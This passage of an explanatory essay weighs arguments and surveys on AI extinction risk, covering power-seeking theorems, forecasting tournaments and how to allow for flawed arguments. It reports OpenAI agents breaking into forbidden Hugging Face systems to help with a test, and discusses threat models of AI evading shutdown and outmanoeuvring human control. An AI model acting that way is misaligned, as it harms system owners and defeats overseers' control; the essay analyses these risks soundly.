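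But whether a straight line counts as slow depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Research ability is what matters here, but it has no agreed scale, so neither side can measure it. Thorstad has given good reasons not to assume an explosion, but they do not show that one is impossible.

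The extinction argument can also be made without a rapid intelligence explosion. AI systems might become more capable than people over several decades and still be hard to control. Someone who accepts Thorstad's case should lower their estimate of extinction risk, especially for the next few years, but needs further reasons to dismiss the danger.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and its preferences among them are random. Being switched off will be its favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten it has a reason to avoid it. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the leading proofs fail to establish the danger. An agent may seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. The proofs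 also have little bearing on trained systems unless training produces goals roughly as the proofs assume, and developers do not choose goals at random.

In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into forbidden systems because access would help them with a test, which is the sort of behaviour that step 2 predicts. But neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators described any resistance when the company shut the agents down, so the attack does not support step 4. The agents were much less capable than the systems in the argument, so their compliance is only weak evidence about what those systems would do.

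### Whether the probabilities have any basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that none of three ways to estimate a risk gives a reliable probability of extinction from AI. Insurers count past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to stand in for one. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

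Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary events reveals little about skill with very rare ones, which weakens any defence of extinction estimates that relies on forecasters' accuracy on other questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unconnected disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each 0.1 per cent, and none of the disasters happens. The probability of that result is 37 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 90 per cent if the second is. The evidence from 100 questions therefore favours the second by a ratio of only about 2.5, although their estimates differ tenfold, and forecasters cannot collect even that much evidence about extinction.

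This is a strong objection to treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker one to using probabilities at all, because people who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide what to do. A government that does nothing because the risk is "speculative" is acting as if the risk were small, and stating a number would at least let others criticise that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This works well for precautions with few drawbacks, but it helps less with ones that have serious drawbacks, such as a long pause in development, which are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

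Their objection, that nobody has grounds for an estimate of 10 per cent, also applies to confident reassurance such as an estimate of 0.01 per cent.

### Replies to the popular objections

Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in more detail than most sceptics do in public. Swoboda and colleagues found few scholarly papers that develop the sceptical case, so they reconstructed three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and tested each.

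One argument, which Thorstad has also made, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. California's governor, for instance, signed laws on faked images and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible, since a measure that reduces bias may do nothing about extinction. Even if the argument succeeded, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not make extinction less likely.

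Another argument is that AI endangers humanity only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so guarding against those failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is either doubtful or empty. Separate groups of researchers, none of them obviously careless, might together produce something dangerous. If failing to foresee that counts as carelessness, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the advice to guard against them is too general to use.

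The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI may pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have real choices before a superintelligence exists. They are not convinced that later attempts to stop it would work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion would probably find a way round them.

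That reply is sound only for someone who grants that such a system will exist, and a sceptic who rejects step 3 does not. The three popular arguments also do not include Thorstad's argument about growth. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger precautions, but readers can judge the reasoning without relying on him.

Schmidt's questions now have a partial answer. OpenAI did turn its agents off, but it took a week after the attack to find out that they were responsible.

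### Where informed people disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. They then compared each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one to find the underlying disagreements. About 40 per cent of these were about causes, such as whether a certain kind of training produces a certain kind of goal. Another 26 per cent were about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values.

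Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the percentages depend on how language models sorted the premises, so the individual comparisons are more useful. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block hostile ones, as a filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks permanent control is impossible, because it would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of faults for a century. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for defences to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

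LeCun is a considered sceptic, whether or not he is right, because he can say which steps in the argument he rejects and why. People can also check part of his position in advance. If defensive AI systems repeatedly fail to stop hostile ones of similar ability, he should become more worried.

### Field's survey of what researchers know

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy suggested that much of the doubt arises because many sceptics do not know the literature or have met only weak versions of its arguments. He added that most experts on AI are not experts on its safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits.

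Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested part of this. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Of these, 63 per cent said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The less familiar people were with the term, the more they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

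His abstract overstates the respondents' ignorance. It says 21 per cent had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. Of the same respondents, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

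The link between familiarity and worry was weak. Field reports a correlation of –0.23, where 0 means no relationship and –1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it shows that about 5 per cent of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other.

Worried people have more reason to study the arguments, so even a strong link between study and worry would not show that studying the arguments makes people worry. Suppose half of 100 researchers are worried and reading changes nobody's mind, but 20 of the worried researchers read the literature and only 10 of the others do. Two-thirds of the readers will be worried, compared with 43 per cent of the non-readers.

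Safety researchers are the clearest example of people who worried about AI risk before studying it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his survey from an AI safety fellowship he had attended. His occupation percentages are consistent with 8 safety researchers in a group of 86, so each of them had a large influence on the results for people who knew the field well. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Researchers who had read the arguments years ago and found them foolish might well not have responded.

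Field also found that the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with some standard ideas in machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how the systems work, but this would be no better than arguing that scepticism comes from ignorance.

Field included a small experiment, which can separate cause from selection. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts and asked about their beliefs before and after reading it. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

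Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If Field had compared only the final answers of two such groups, he would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one point or more on his five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but could still easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, so the survey didn't test the effect of studying a subject.

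### Weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has arranged much longer encounters. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They debated in teams for months and could earn money by writing persuasive explanations. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert on AI gave it 3 per cent. Both figures are below the AI Impacts median, partly because they cover only the period to 2100 and exclude disempowerment.

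The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical read each other's arguments, questioned experts and discussed their differences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives their final estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group, and neither group's estimates had changed much.

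These sceptics were familiar with the arguments, so ignorance of the literature cannot explain their doubt. The worried group had also considered the sceptics' case. The result is evidence against the hope that everyone would agree if they studied more, though 22 people are too few to show how others would respond.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should close the gap between the groups by only about 5 per cent on average, or one percentage point out of 20. They agreed more about the distant future, so much of their dispute was about how soon a disaster might come. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per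 cent, for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

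A reader who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of progress, because the likelihood ratio in their favour on this question is 8.6 divided by 2.3, or about 3.7. But the forecasts concern only the third step of the extinction argument, not whether advanced systems would resist correction or whether people could stop them. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament, and the institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

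### Allowing for a flawed argument

An outsider who has followed the dispute may find the extinction argument persuasive and still suspect that it contains a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains how to allow for that possibility. It discusses risks such as the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment that some people feared would destroy the Earth. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, the chance of an error matters far more than the calculated risk.

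Their formula averages over the two possibilities:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a reader thinks the argument for extinction risk has a 20 per cent chance of being sound. The reader puts the risk at 30 per cent if the argument is sound and 1 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or 6.8 per cent. The reader thinks the argument probably fails but still gives extinction a substantial probability.

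The formula limits how confidently a sceptic can dismiss the risk in the same way. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is only 0.01 per cent, is 90 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5 per cent if it were not. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.5 per cent, some 50 times the argument's figure.

| Argument for | Risk if sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
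|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30% | 20% | 1% | 6.8% |
| High risk | 30% | 50% | 1% | 15.5% |
| Low risk | 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Low risk | 0.01% | 99% | 5% | 0.06% |

The sceptical group's median of 0.12 per cent is demanding by this standard. A sceptic who holds it while admitting a 10 per cent chance of having reasoned badly must think that the risk would be no more than 1.2 per cent in that case. Extreme pessimism is just as demanding. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Yampolskiy allows a 5 per cent chance that his argument is flawed, he must believe that the risk would be at least 80 per cent even then.

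Someone could misuse the formula to keep any frightening claim alive, since no argument against it is certain to be sound. To guard against this, the figure for the risk if the argument is flawed needs its own support. For the collider, even if one safety calculation were wrong, there would still be the observation that cosmic rays have been colliding with the Earth at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. For AI, an outsider has to consider how large the risk would be if Thorstad were wrong about growth, or if the five steps failed but people could still use AI to make weapons. These figures are rough judgments, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, but the formula at least shows how much each one affects the total. In the first row of the table, cutting the risk if the argument is flawed from 1 per cent to 0.1 lowers the total only from 6.8 to about 6.1. In the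 third row, cutting it from 5 per cent to 0.1 lowers the total from 0.5 to about 0.02.

### How much study an outsider owes

Yampolskiy thinks there is "no excuse" for commentators who have not read the main books or surveys on AI risk. That is a reasonable standard for anyone who publishes a refutation, since a person who has not read an argument cannot know where it fails. But it is too demanding for people who only withhold belief, because many movements make alarming claims and nobody has time to read all of their literature.

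Swoboda and colleagues found that the academic literature on extinction contains far more work by proponents than by critics, so a conscientious student will read the best version of the case for alarm but find the case against it mostly in newspaper quotations. Yampolskiy's test of expertise adds to the problem, because if only safety researchers count as the right experts, most of the judges will be people who were worried enough to join the field. Readers can correct for this by reading a detailed critic, such as Thorstad, alongside each major statement of the argument.

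How much a person should know about the arguments depends on what they claim. Someone who says "I don't know" about extinction should know roughly what the surveys asked and be able to say what evidence would help. Someone who says the fear is nonsense should be able to state the five steps fairly and name the one that fails. A believer who confidently repeats "10 per cent" should know that the figure includes disempowerment and comes from a tenth of the people invited. Yampolskiy reserves the word "denial" for people who dismiss risks from existing systems. He calls doubt about future superintelligence "scepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

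The duty grows with a person's influence and with the harm a wrong decision would do. In the earlier examples, a cheap precaution was worth taking at any probability above 0.4 per cent, and an expensive one only above 10 per cent. A voter who puts the probability at 6.8 per cent can support the cheap precaution and stop reading, because no likely discovery would change that decision. A legislator with the same estimate who must vote on the expensive precaution should keep reading. If further study raised the legislator's confidence in the extinction argument from 20 per cent to just over 31, the estimate would pass 10 per cent and the right vote would change.
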